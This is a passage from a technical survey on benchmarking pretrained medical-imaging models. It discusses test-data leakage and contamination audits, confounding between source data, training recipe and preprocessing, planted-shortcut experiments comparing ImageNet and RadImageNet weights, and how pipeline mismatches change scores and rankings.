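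The experiments by Kumar and colleagues fit the theory. Over ten distribution shifts, linear probing averaged 66.2% accuracy on OOD tests and full fine-tuning averaged 59.3%. Full fine-tuning did better on only two of the ten shifts, and in both the OOD images closely resembled the training data. Training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model, which should reduce the distortion, raised the average to 68.9%.

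This explanation can account for most of what Yu and colleagues saw. If it is right, linear probing wins only when the pretrained features are good. On OfficeHome, the MoCo-v2 features were much worse than the supervised ones (43.4% against 67.9% with linear probing), so full fine-tuning could improve them more and damage them less. Kumar and colleagues had already found that linear probing can win with MoCo-v2 weights on other datasets, and that full fine-tuning can win with the weaker features of the original MoCo. So self-supervised weights don't reliably remove linear probing's advantage, as they would if leaked labels were its only cause.

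The two explanations are also hard to distinguish in principle. Kumar and colleagues assume that the pretrained features suit both the ID and the OOD data, and they note that one way to get such features is to pretrain on data that cover both, which would expose the model to the test domain before the test. A win for linear probing therefore shows that the pretrained features suit the test domain, but not whether this is because the pretraining data included that domain or because the features are good in general.

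The first recommendation has a further limit, because self-supervised pretraining still uses a dataset's images even though it doesn't use the labels. MoCo-v2 weights, for example, are trained on ImageNet's images. Likewise, in a medical study, hospital B's data are not new to a checkpoint that was pretrained on that hospital's images without labels.

### Taking the test domain out of pretraining

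A more direct test is to remove the suspected domain from the pretraining data and retrain the model. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to CLIP, a method for matching images with text. CLIP models trained on web images do unusually well on sketches, paintings and other renditions of objects, and researchers had taken this as a sign of robustness.

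Mayilvahanan's earlier work had removed training images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still generalized well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were renditions in the same style as the test images, though not copies of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use "sample contamination" for training images that closely resemble test images and "domain contamination" for those that only share their style.

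To remove the whole domain of renditions, the researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set a strict threshold, so that about 98% of the images accepted as natural were correctly classified. This left 57 million images. CLIP did markedly worse on renditions when trained on these alone, which suggests that much of its apparent robustness came from training on the test domain. This is much stronger evidence for leakage than the comparison of linear probing with fine-tuning, because the researchers directly changed the model's exposure to the test domain.

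Few groups can afford to retrain a model of this size. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) describes a cheaper approximation that makes an already trained CLIP model "unlearn" certain domains. The method trains the model until an image's domain within the DomainNet dataset can no longer be identified from its features, while further training on 595,000 general images preserves the model's other knowledge. The result is not equivalent to a model that was never trained on those domains, because that training can still improve the features even when they no longer identify the domain.

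In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) split the test images and kept the model unchanged. They first measured how similar each test image was to its closest match in a web dataset of 400 million images, but this only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. How closely the pretrained model already matched the image with the name of its class was a better predictor. They called the well-matched images "in-pretraining" and the poorly matched ones "out-of-pretraining".

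The best single method, CLIPood, averaged 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the others. Part of this drop is unrelated to pretraining exposure, because the poorly matched images are harder. Many show the object small in a busy scene, and even a model that had also trained on the test domain fell from 91.0% to 75.8%. The names of the two groups are also misleading, because a model can match an image well without having trained on it, or match it badly after training on it. Still, the split shows that a method's lead can come entirely from images the pretrained model already handled well. CLIPood was 0.6 points ahead of a combination of two older methods on the well-matched images and 0.1 points behind it on the rest.

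### Shared patients and shared hospitals in a cancer archive

Medical data have one advantage over web images, which is that they sometimes carry identifiers. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public archive that includes digital slides of tumours. Each slide has a barcode that gives the contributing site, the patient and the slide, in that order. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, used these barcodes to compare eight training sets with four test sets for models that answer questions about slides. For patients (cases, in TCGA's terms), they calculated

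overlap = (test patients who are also in the training set) / (all test patients),

and they did the same for contributing sites.

A training set called WSI-Bench contained 92.3% of the patients in one test set, SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, and every patient in another, WSI-VQA. It also shared 83.1% of the patients in its own official test set. Other pairs shared fewer patients, or none, but three of the four below still shared most of their hospitals:

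| Training set | Test set | Shared patients | Shared hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-VQA (training part) | WSI-VQA | 0% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA | 66.3% | 94.7% |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench-VQA-TCGA | 0% | 85.5% |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench-VQA-TCGA | 0% | 11.0% |

The first row is a correct split by patient, and most reviewers would accept it. But every hospital in the test set also contributed training slides, so a model could learn how that hospital stains and scans slides. A simple classifier could identify the site a slide came from using a pathology model's features, with an AUC of 0.955 for one model and 0.980 for another. Some of that performance may reflect differences between the tumours, if different sites sent different cancers.

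To estimate how much the overlap raises scores, Zhang and colleagues tested WSI-LLaVA, a model trained on WSI-Bench, on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA. In each of the four subsets they report, its accuracy was higher on exposed questions than on clean ones, by 3.4 to 7.5 points.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because few of the questions were clean. The largest gap was on microscopy questions, where the model correctly answered 71.8% of 78 exposed questions and 64.3% of 14 clean ones, or nine questions. One more correct answer would have raised the clean figure to 71.4% and almost closed the gap. The largest subset had 58 clean questions and a gap of 3.8 points, for which the published counts give a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to +17. The four subsets also aren't independent, because one contains another. A study would need roughly 1,400 questions in each group to have an 80% chance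 of detecting a true gap of five points.

The clean questions may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to exposure. Running the same comparison on a model that had never trained on any of these patients would have helped rule this out.

The overlap between training and test patients is beyond doubt, but its effect on the published scores is still uncertain. Zhang and colleagues point out that the highest accuracies come from models with heavy overlap, but there are large exceptions. On SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, SlideChat scored 81.2% with no shared patients, close to WSI-LLaVA's 82.5%, while PathGen-LLaVA scored only 46.5% with 94.3% of the test patients in its training data.

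### Test sets that contain each other

Two test sets can also overlap with each other, which a table that only compares training data with test data will miss. Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, searched seven public segmentation test sets for repeated images. They found that 55 of the 60 test images in CVC-300, a colonoscopy dataset, are also in CVC-ColonDB, another colonoscopy dataset.

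A model that does well on both has therefore passed little more than one test. Pooling them also exaggerates the precision of the result. Together they have 420 test images, but only 365 different ones, and 55 of those count twice. If the images are otherwise independent, the variance of the pooled average is

σ² × (310 × 1² + 55 × 2²) / 420² ≈ σ² / 333,

where σ² is the variance of the score between images. The pooled average is as precise as one from 333 images, so it's better to drop the duplicates and keep 365.

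Nataraj and colleagues found that 20 of the 78 test images in BUSI, a breast ultrasound dataset, were near-duplicates of training or validation images, probably from the same patients. Every model fine-tuned on the released split is exposed to this overlap, but it may help some models more than others, so it can affect their ranking as well as their scores.

### A procedure for checking

The first step is to match the test set's identifiers against those of every dataset in the lineage table and any data used to choose settings, and the next is to match the test sets against each other. Overlap is unknown for any item without an identifier. In QaTa-COV19, a chest X-ray dataset that Nataraj and colleagues checked, no test patient's identifier appears in the training or validation data, but 2,354 of the 5,716 training images have no patient identifier. Matching also misses files that someone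 has renamed or re-exported, so the overlap it finds is a minimum.

The next step is to compare release dates, as with TAIX Ray. The relevant date is when the images first became public, which can be earlier than the dataset's name suggests. Nataraj and colleagues cite a 2017 paper for CVC-300 and a 2012 paper for CVC-ColonDB, so someone going by the newer paper could have mistaken five-year-old images for new ones.

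The next step is to search for near-duplicates. Nataraj and colleagues shrank every image to a grey thumbnail of 64 by 64 pixels and flagged pairs with a correlation above 0.98. This method takes little compute and finds copies that differ in size or compression, but it will probably miss heavily cropped or rotated ones. Comparing neural network features can find those too, but produces more false alarms.

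Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, show how serious the false alarms can be. They compared the images in three medical question-answering benchmarks with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a collection that many developers use for pretraining. They set the threshold so that only 1% of the figures matched another figure in the collection. The search flagged 19.8% of the images in a benchmark called SLAKE when it used one network's features, and 4.2% when it used another's. It seemed to be working, because it flagged none of 2,000 paintings and 2,000 everyday photographs.

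They then compared all 20 flagged SLAKE images with their matches by eye. In 19 cases the two images showed different patients, and the remaining case was uncertain. Chest X-rays taken from the same angle look alike, so a threshold that works for photographs will flag many of them. Someone has to look at the pairs before calling them duplicates.

### What an overlap signal does not prove

Even a true match shows only that an image was in a dataset, not that a particular model trained on that dataset or that the training raised the model's score. Xu, Wu and Ryu checked for a benefit by measuring how much probability four models assigned to the correct answers. The models did not consistently assign more probability to the answers for flagged images. The differences were small, went in both directions, and were about as large as those between models in general.

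They made the same comparison with BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model with no known training on medical questions. This control also showed that two tests were unreliable. Both tests identify questions that are suspiciously easy for a model, and both had suggested that CheXagent (one of the ten models in the chest X-ray benchmark) and another model had been trained on SLAKE. But the same 25 questions were "easiest" for those two models and for BLIP-2, and most had short, predictable answers, such as yes or no.

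A third test was more reliable. It checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a random order, which may happen if the model has trained on the benchmark file. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, all five medical and general models tested, including CheXagent, assigned a higher probability to the published order, but BLIP-2 did not. On another benchmark, PathVQA, the test flagged BLIP-2 as well as one of the five models, so the cause was probably the way the file groups its questions. The test only works on models that assign probabilities to text, so it cannot be used on ordinary image classifiers.

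For models with secret pretraining data, Zhang and colleagues also suggest treating it as a sign of contamination when a simple classifier can recover the patient or the hospital from a model's features. This inference seems too strong, because slides from one laboratory look alike, and a good encoder would probably pick up the resemblance even if it had never trained on that laboratory's slides.

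Finding no signal also proves little, because all of these searches require something to compare the test images with, and a developer's private pretraining data are unavailable.

### Repeating the analysis without the exposed cases

Once the exposed cases are known, the most useful check is to remove them and compare the models again. Removing the same cases for every model, including models that were not exposed to them, keeps the test the same for all. If the ranking stays the same and enough cases remain to detect the gap between models, exposure to the removed cases can't explain the ranking. If only a few dozen cases remain, the result is inconclusive, even if the ranking does not change.

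Exposure at the level of the hospital affects every case from that hospital, so removing cases can't fix it. The remedy is to test on data from another hospital, which for TCGA means data from outside the archive.

Exposure isn't always a fault. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system trained on everyone in the world. It would never be used on a new face, and its users would have no reason to complain. Similarly, if hospital B wants a model for its own patients, it doesn't matter that one candidate was pretrained on the hospital's old images. A test on new patients at hospital B is still the right test, because the hospital would benefit from that exposure in practice. But the same score would be a poor guide for a hospital whose images the model has never trained on.

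## Separating the effects of source data, training recipe and software

Testing on new data removes exposure but not confounding. In the invented comparison of six pneumonia classifiers, the source data and the image size changed together. Suppose that at hospital C the average AUC is 0.82 for the classifiers that started from photographs and use 224-pixel images, and 0.87 for those that started from chest X-rays and use 512-pixel images. To find out how much of that gap comes from the source data and how much from the image size, the groups have to build the two missing combinations:

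| Starting checkpoint | 224 pixels | 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Here the gap divides neatly. Changing the source dataset adds 0.02 at either image size, and changing the image size adds 0.03 from either checkpoint. But suppose both new combinations had scored 0.82. Neither change would then help without the other, and there would be no sensible way to split the credit. Statisticians call this an interaction. If *Y*(*s*, *z*) is the AUC with source dataset *s* and image size *z*,

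interaction = [*Y*(X-rays, 512) − *Y*(photographs, 512)] − [*Y*(X-rays, 224) − *Y*(photographs, 224)].

The interaction is 0 in the table and 0.05 in the second case. When the interaction is large, the effect of the source dataset depends on the image size.

The same grid works for any two factors, including source data and training recipe, but the number of combinations doubles with each factor added. Most studies therefore change one factor and hold the rest constant. This measures the effect only under one set of conditions, so the change is worth repeating under the other model's conditions.

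### Planted shortcuts as a test of source data

Juodelyte and colleagues ran the most direct medical test of source data. They compared weights pretrained on ImageNet with weights pretrained on RadImageNet, a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images, keeping the architecture and fine-tuning settings the same. They then measured how much each model relied on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease.

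The researchers created the shortcuts by adding artifacts to the images. One was a small text tag near the corner. Another was denoising, a slight smoothing like that applied by scanner software, and a third was Poisson noise, the grain that appears when few X-ray photons reach the detector. They chose levels of smoothing and noise too faint to see. During fine-tuning, they added the artifact to between 0% and 100% of the positive images, those showing a lung mass. In the OOD test, they reversed the association by putting the artifact on every negative image instead. A model that had learned to detect masses would perform almost as well on this test, while one that had learned to detect the artifact would get the answers backwards.

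The two sets of weights did about equally well on the ID test, where the shortcut still worked, but differed greatly on reversed CT scans. With the tag, AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for ImageNet and to 0.22 for RadImageNet. With denoising, it fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet, but only from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet. An AUC of 0.02 means that the model scored a patient with a mass above one without in only 2% of pairs, so it was relying almost entirely on the tag. RadImageNet weights made the model less dependent on the tag but hardly robust to it, since an AUC of 0.22 is still far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

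The tag and denoising produced the same pattern in chest X-rays. Juodelyte and colleagues also tested a more natural shortcut, the patient's gender. They chose training X-rays so that those showing atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, came more often from women, and reversed this in the test data. Models pretrained on RadImageNet still lost less performance than those pretrained on ImageNet, but the difference was smaller than with the artificial shortcuts.

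Poisson noise on X-rays was the exception, because models with either set of weights relied on it heavily. On CT scans, RadImageNet was again more robust. Noise changes each pixel independently in an X-ray but forms streaks in a CT scan. To check whether this difference explained the exception, the researchers also added pixel-by-pixel noise to the CT scans, and RadImageNet kept its advantage. RadImageNet contains no X-rays, so the researchers suggest that its weights lack features that resist this noise in X-rays. If so, pretraining on medical images may not protect a model that is used on a different type of medical image.

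A further control, training networks from random weights, was easy to misread on the lung-mass X-rays. These networks' OOD scores stayed steady however strongly the shortcuts were associated with the label, because the networks had learned very little and mostly gave the more common answer, "no mass", whatever the image. On the CT scans, which had equal numbers of positive and negative images, networks trained from random weights did about as badly as those that started from ImageNet weights.

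### What the ImageNet–RadImageNet comparison isolates

This experiment changes only the pretrained weights, but the two sets of weights differ in more than the subject of the images they were trained on. ImageNet has colour photographs in 1,000 classes, and RadImageNet has greyscale images in 165. RadImageNet's 1.35 million images come from 131,872 patients, about ten each, so they are probably less varied than the same number of unrelated photographs. Different teams may also have pretrained the two networks with different settings. Any of these differences could affect how readily a model learns a shortcut.

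Fine-tuning also lasted longer for RadImageNet, averaging 141 epochs (passes through the training data) against 72 for ImageNet. In both cases, training stopped after 30 epochs without improvement on the validation images, which also contained the shortcut. A model that learned the shortcut quickly could reach a nearly perfect validation score and stop early, so the shorter training may be a result of shortcut learning rather than its cause. Testing both models after the same number of epochs, and again at the same ID score, would help to show which is the case.

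The X-ray results for lung masses come from a test set of only 83 images, about 25 of them positive. With a test set of that size, a standard formula gives an AUC of 0.80 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.91. The CT results are much more precise because their test set had 1,710 images.

Another weakness is the small number of models. Juodelyte and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, fine-tuning five times on overlapping parts of the training data. They report p-values between 0.008 and 0.032 for the gender shortcut. Ten scores can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value when comparing five scores with five others is 2/252, or 0.008, which matches the lowest value they report. The test therefore seems to have treated each fold as an independent result, although the overlap in training data calls for a statistical correction.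 All the folds for one source also start from the same pretrained weights, so they cannot show whether models fine-tuned from a second RadImageNet pretraining run would be equally robust.

The result holds across four architectures (ResNet50, InceptionV3, InceptionResNetV2 and DenseNet121), so it is less likely to be specific to one checkpoint. All four are convolutional networks, and the researchers did not test transformers.

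### Editing the source images

Replacing a whole source dataset changes many things, so a more precise experiment changes one property of the images and repeats the pretraining. Members of the same group did this in a follow-up, *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2024). They pretrained ResNet-50 networks themselves on both datasets, then fine-tuned them on 375 images of either lung CT or knee MRI. With noise or denoising again planted as a shortcut, ImageNet was still the less robust source. This result from new checkpoints makes it less likely that the original one came from a peculiarity of the earlier checkpoints.

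They suspected that the cause was spatial frequency, which is high for fine grain and sharp edges and low for broad areas of light and dark. They measured which frequencies most affected each network's training error. The ImageNet network was more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and the RadImageNet network to low ones. Fine-tuning changed these sensitivities only slightly. The planted artifacts lay mainly in the middle and high frequencies, to which the ImageNet network was more sensitive.

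To test the explanation, Lu and colleagues edited the source images in opposite directions. They removed the high frequencies from ImageNet, and they strengthened those of RadImageNet by giving every frequency the same weight. For an image *I* with Fourier transform *F*(*I*), which describes the image as a sum of waves, this second edit is

*I*<sub>n</sub> = *F*<sup>−1</sup>(*F*(*I*) / |*F*(*I*)|).

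Dividing each wave by its size makes all the waves equally strong without changing their positions. The result was then rescaled to the original brightness and contrast.

The network pretrained on edited RadImageNet images now learned the shortcut, while the one pretrained on filtered ImageNet images became about as robust as the original RadImageNet network, or more so. This is better evidence about causes than the original comparison because the researchers changed the suspected property themselves, which lowered robustness in one case and raised it in the other. It also means that pretraining on photographs can make a network robust to this kind of shortcut.

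In the ImageNet half of the experiment, however, Lu and colleagues also changed the labels. Many of the 1,000 classes looked too similar without fine detail, so they merged the classes into three: living things, artifacts and miscellaneous. Some of the gain in robustness could come from the simpler labels. The RadImageNet half doesn't have this problem. Neither half explains the gender result, since the experiment covered only noise and denoising.

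A more recent comparison suggests that RadImageNet weights are not robust in general. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI Contrast Dose Simulation*, froze five pretrained networks and trained a simple classifier on the features of each. RadImageNet's ResNet50 beat ImageNet's on three of four tasks, with an AUC of 0.940 against 0.865 for meniscus tears in the knee, but scored 0.684 against 0.752 on thyroid ultrasound. The researchers also measured how much each network's features changed when they altered the images' brightness and contrast or added mild noise. RadImageNet was the least stable of the five, or nearly so. Two of the other networks had an unfair advantage, because their preprocessing cancels most changes in brightness. The remaining two were ImageNet networks, and at least one of them was probably more stable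 than RadImageNet. The study did not test for shortcuts, and a model can resist one kind of disturbance while being sensitive to another.

### How the recipe can reverse a ranking

Juodelyte and colleagues did all their fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the best value can depend on the starting weights. Three of the researchers had run into this problem a year earlier, in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina, 2023). RadImageNet's developers had reported that it outperformed ImageNet on radiology tasks. When the three researchers repeated some of those tests and added others, ImageNet had the highest AUC on six of seven datasets. The original study had trained for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the new one for up to 200 epochs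 at a tenth of that rate. Differences in data preparation may also have contributed to the different result. The three researchers concluded that the ranking depended on such settings, and recommended a higher learning rate and more epochs for RadImageNet.

Their results contain another example of an interaction, in which the effect of the source data depended on the fine-tuning method. They fine-tuned each network in two ways, either updating all the weights from the start or training only the last layer first. Training the last layer first raised ImageNet's average AUC on all seven datasets but lowered RadImageNet's on five. On mammograms, ImageNet led by 1.1 points (75.4 against 74.3) when all the weights were updated from the start and by 6.9 points (77.3 against 70.4) when the last layer was trained first. The scores varied by one to five points between folds, so the size of the change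 is uncertain, but a study using only one method would have given a very different impression of the source data depending on which one it used.

In November 2026, a chest X-ray study showed a complete reversal. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model*, compared EVA-X-S, a small transformer that its developers had pretrained on about 520,000 unlabelled chest X-rays, with an ensemble that averages the predictions of five networks that started from ImageNet weights. They fine-tuned all the models on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on its official test set of 25,596 images.

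The comparison used two training recipes. The "shared" recipe gave extra weight to positive and difficult cases and blended pairs of training images, a technique called Mixup. The "EVA-X" recipe used the EVA-X-S developers' settings, with an ordinary loss, no Mixup, larger batches and a different learning-rate schedule. The table gives the AUC averaged over 14 findings.

| Recipe | EVA-X-S | DenseNet121 (ImageNet) | Five ImageNet models, averaged |
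|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.814 |
| EVA-X | 0.828 | 0.805 | 0.817 |

The ensemble beat EVA-X-S by 0.0166 (95% interval 0.0118 to 0.0208) under the shared recipe but lost by 0.0109 (0.0076 to 0.0142) under the EVA-X recipe. Someone who tried to control for the recipe by using the shared one for every model would have concluded that pretraining on chest X-rays was a disadvantage.

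The swap in the other direction is just as informative. Had the EVA-X recipe simply been better, it would have lifted the ImageNet models too. DenseNet121, the best of them under the shared recipe, instead went from 0.808 to 0.805. Comparing it with EVA-X-S, the interaction is

(0.828 − 0.805) − (0.798 − 0.808) = 0.033,

which is larger than the gap between the two models under either recipe.

EVA-X-S's lead under its own recipe is unlikely to be due to chance in fine-tuning. Over three seeds, its AUC stayed between 0.827 and 0.828, and DenseNet121's between 0.805 and 0.809. The 0.798 figure is less certain because it comes from a single run and the shared recipe could be unstable. Under that recipe, the ImageNet-pretrained transformer ViT-B/16 failed to train properly and scored only 0.705, but it reached 0.787 with a lower learning rate. The shared recipe may therefore suit transformers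 badly, whatever their pretraining. Fine-tuning a network with EVA-X-S's architecture from ImageNet weights under both recipes would test this.

That missing network is also why Seelaboyina and Khan say their controls do not isolate pretraining, because EVA-X-S and the ImageNet models still differ in architecture. A smaller difference is that only EVA-X-S used a setting that makes smaller updates to the earlier layers. Another is that its pretraining data included unlabelled images from ChestX-ray14, which gave it hospital-level and dataset-level exposure to the test set. Its developers say they left out the test images, but Seelaboyina and Khan could not verify this. The comparison is also an ID test, and nobody has reported whether the recipe reverses the ranking at a new hospital.

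A recipe combines several settings, and the swap does not show which of them hurt EVA-X-S. Not every comparison needs that answer. A hospital choosing a model can compare the candidates using settings that suit each one, provided that the developers tuned them all with similar effort, but a researcher asking about pretraining needs the grid.

### What TorchXRayVision standardizes

Two groups using the same weights and recipe can still get different scores because their software prepares the images differently. A shared library removes this difference. *TorchXRayVision* provides a common pipeline because "small but important differences" in data organization and processing make published results hard to compare. The library standardizes pixel values, image size, labels and the way users load pretrained weights.

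All its models expect pixel values between −1024 and 1024. The library maps a stored value *x* to

*x*′ = 2048 × *x* / *x*<sub>max</sub> − 1024,

where *x*<sub>max</sub> is the largest value the file format allows, such as 255 for an 8-bit file. Many other pipelines stretch each image so that its own darkest and brightest pixels fill the range. The library avoids this because stretching increases the contrast of some images more than others and could remove information.

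The library's scaling rule can make images too dark if the user enters the wrong maximum pixel value. Suppose a detector records values from 0 to 4,095 and the hospital stores them in a 16-bit file, which allows values up to 65,535. If the user enters 65,535 as the maximum, the brightest pixel becomes −896, and the whole image falls within the darkest 6% of the output range. Every model in the library would then receive a nearly black image.

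The library also resizes each image to the size the model was trained on, using bilinear interpolation (each new pixel is a weighted average of its nearest neighbours). This makes the models easy to exchange, but their inputs can still differ in resolution. The general-purpose DenseNet works at 224 pixels and the ResNet at 512, so a gap between them in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues could come from architecture or resolution.

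For labels, the library puts every dataset's findings in the same order and marks a missing finding as "no information" instead of "absent". It also adjusts the models' outputs. If *t* is the threshold that best separates positive from negative cases in held-out data from the training datasets, an output *p* becomes

*p* / (2*t*) when *p* ≤ *t*, and 1 − (1 − *p*) / (2(1 − *t*)) otherwise.

This moves the threshold to 0.5 without changing the order of the cases, so AUC stays the same. Sensitivity and specificity at 0.5 do change, and an outside model without this adjustment would be at a disadvantage on those measures.

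Another tool in the library can repeat the planted-shortcut experiment with a natural shortcut. It combines two datasets so that, for instance, most positive training images come from hospital A and most negative ones from hospital B. The test set reverses these proportions, so a model that has learned to recognize the hospital will do badly.

### One pipeline for all, or each model's own

A common pipeline can give all its models the same fault. If the resizing step blurs the thin line that marks a collapsed lung, every model in the library may miss it, and their agreement will look like evidence that those cases are hard. The pipeline also exposes an outside model trained on differently prepared images to a distribution shift that the library's own models don't face.

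TorchXRayVision deals with this for two outside chest X-ray models, from JF Healthcare and Stanford, by adapting them to accept its pixel scale. *nnFoundation* (2026), a comparison of models for three-dimensional scans, gave each model the voxel spacing and intensity scaling from its own pretraining where these were known. Merlin also kept its original cropping on its pretraining dataset, while the scans for other models were cropped around the organs of interest. This is fairer to Merlin in one way, but the models no longer received scans of the same part of the body.

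When a study runs each model with its own preprocessing, it compares the combinations of model and preprocessing. This suits a hospital, which would install the two together. But differences in preprocessing confound claims about weights or architecture, and the best remedy is to retrain the models on identically preprocessed images.

### How much image preparation changes accuracy and rankings

The largest measured effect in medical images came from mistakenly training on sharper images than those used for testing. *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (Gavril, Arhire and Iftene, 2026) describes an entry to a competition with 11 sets of small medical images. The researchers enlarged the test images from 28 to 64 pixels wide, but first trained their ConvNeXt-Tiny network on versions that were originally 64 pixels wide. It scored 0.568 on the competition's measure,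 which combines accuracy across all the tasks and has a maximum of 1. When they shrank and enlarged the training images in the same way as the test images, it scored 0.733.

With matched images, ConvNeXt-Tiny beat the best versions of two smaller networks, EfficientNet-B0 (0.723) and ResNet-18 (0.705), but with mismatched images it would have scored far below both. The mismatch did not show up in the validation scores because the validation images were as sharp as the training images. The low score comes from a preliminary run, so other settings may have differed slightly. Also, few medical studies use images this small.

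Smaller mismatches between training and testing software also affect accuracy. *SysNoise* (2023) trained networks on ImageNet photographs with one set of software and tested them with another. A ResNet-50 trained on images resized with the Pillow library classified 76.6% of test images correctly when Pillow also resized the test images, and 75.3% when another library, OpenCV, did. The resizing method is called "bilinear" in both libraries, but the implementations differ. With a cruder method that copies the nearest pixel, accuracy fell to 72.2%. Changing the program that decodes the compressed image files lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by about one percentage point.

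Combining several mismatches had larger effects, as the next table shows. The combination included differences in decoding, resizing, colour conversion and numerical precision, plus a rounding difference inside the two ResNets.

| Network | Matched software (% correct) | Combined mismatch (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.6 | 69.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 72.4 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.0 | 76.9 |
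| Swin-Tiny | 81.3 | 76.4 |

If only the ResNet-50 has the software mismatch, as happens when an outside model is run in someone else's pipeline, it scores below the smaller ResNet-34. If both models have it, the ResNet-50 stays ahead. But a mismatch that affects every model can still change a ranking if some models are more sensitive to it than others. Swin-Tiny, for example, leads EfficientNet-B2 by 1.3 points with matched software and trails it by half a point with mismatched software.

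Training can reduce this sensitivity. When the researchers picked a resizing method at random for each training step, the ResNet-50 scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with each of the six methods they tested. In a comparison, every model would need the same treatment.

Cropping is easy to overlook because papers often don't mention it. According to *MLModelScope* (2020), omitting the usual crop to the centre of the image changed the accuracy of well-known networks by 1.45 to 7.5 points. Because the effect varies so much between networks, a benchmark that omits the crop for all of them could easily rank them wrongly.

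### From the scanner's file to the network's input

Hospitals store most scans as DICOM files, which hold raw pixel values and instructions for displaying them. Converting these files involves choices that converting ordinary photographs does not. Low values mean white in some files and black in others. Some files also contain a lookup table for converting stored values into shades of grey.

Recent studies convert image files in different ways. *Image-Based Breast Implant Detection for Mammography Dataset Curation and Near-Real-Time Deployment* (2026) applied the lookup table where a file had one and scaled the result to between −1 and 1. For its chest X-rays, *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) took the raw values, inverted the images stored with reversed brightness, rescaled each image using its own darkest and brightest pixels,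 and reduced it to 256 shades. Both procedures are reasonable, but they can turn the same file into visibly different pictures, and neither matches TorchXRayVision's scaling.

Reducing images to 256 shades (8 bits) lowered the average AUC from 0.772 to 0.759 in *WindowNet*, a study of chest X-ray classification. *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection* also reports that validation performance fell after mammograms were exported as 8-bit files and recovered when they were exported as 16-bit files. The 0.013 drop in AUC is about as large as the gap between EVA-X-S and the ImageNet ensemble.

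No medical study seems to have tested how DICOM conversion changes the ranking of several models. The closest evidence comes from phone cameras, whose raw files also need software to turn them into pictures. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) converted the same raw photographs with two programs. A classifier got 54.75% right after conversion with ImageMagick and 49.96% with Adobe Photoshop, and 14% of its predictions were unstable. That is much larger than the difference in accuracy, presumably because some answers improved while others got worse. A model can therefore have similar accuracy with two conversions and still give different predictions for many patients.

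### A short test for pipeline mismatch

A group can check for these problems in an afternoon if the developers have published their preprocessing code:

1. Run the model on a public dataset for which its developers report a score. A result well below theirs suggests a mismatch, although a close match doesn't rule one out at a new hospital.
2. Put about 20 files, including some from each scanner, through both the developers' preprocessing and the study's. Compare the numbers that reach the network: the image's dimensions, minimum, maximum and average, and the order of the colour channels. Then display both versions to find reversed, rotated or cropped images.
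3. Score a few hundred cases with both pipelines and plot one set of outputs against the other. Points far from the diagonal show which patients the preparation affects.
4. If the outputs differ noticeably, score the whole test set both ways for every model.

Resizing is worth checking early. *ML-EXray* (2021) introduced four common errors into image classifiers on phones. The wrong resizing function did the most damage, followed by the wrong order of colour channels, the wrong pixel scale and rotated images.

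Suppose that a library's own model scores 0.85 in the common pipeline and an outside model scores 0.81. When the outside model is run with its developers' preprocessing, it scores 0.84, while the library's model stays at 0.85. The gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01, so three-quarters of it came from image preparation. X-Raydar's near-chance specificity in the chest X-ray benchmark is a good reason to test outside models with their developers' preprocessing.

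Some models will fail step 1 for other reasons. Seelaboyina and Khan's EVA-X-S reached 0.828, while its developers had published 0.833. The developers used different augmentation and chose their checkpoint by its score on the test set, which inflates the result. Seelaboyina and Khan also normalized the images with ImageNet's statistics instead of those in the EVA-X code, and did not measure the effect. Rerunning the fine-tuning with the EVA-X statistics would show whether the model's lead over the ImageNet ensemble is larger than they reported.

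## Measuring robustness to distribution shift when training data differ

After removing exposure and confounding from a comparison, researchers still have to turn each model's ID and OOD scores into a measure of robustness. Different measures can rank the same models differently, and even the most carefully designed measure can be misleading when the models' training data differ.

The simplest measure is the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. A hospital choosing a model needs little else, but a high OOD score may only mean that the model is good at the task everywhere. Subtracting the OOD score from the in-distribution (ID) score gives the drop, which is closer to what people usually mean by robustness. However, a poor model, such as X-Raydar in the chest X-ray benchmark, can't drop far because its ID score is already low.

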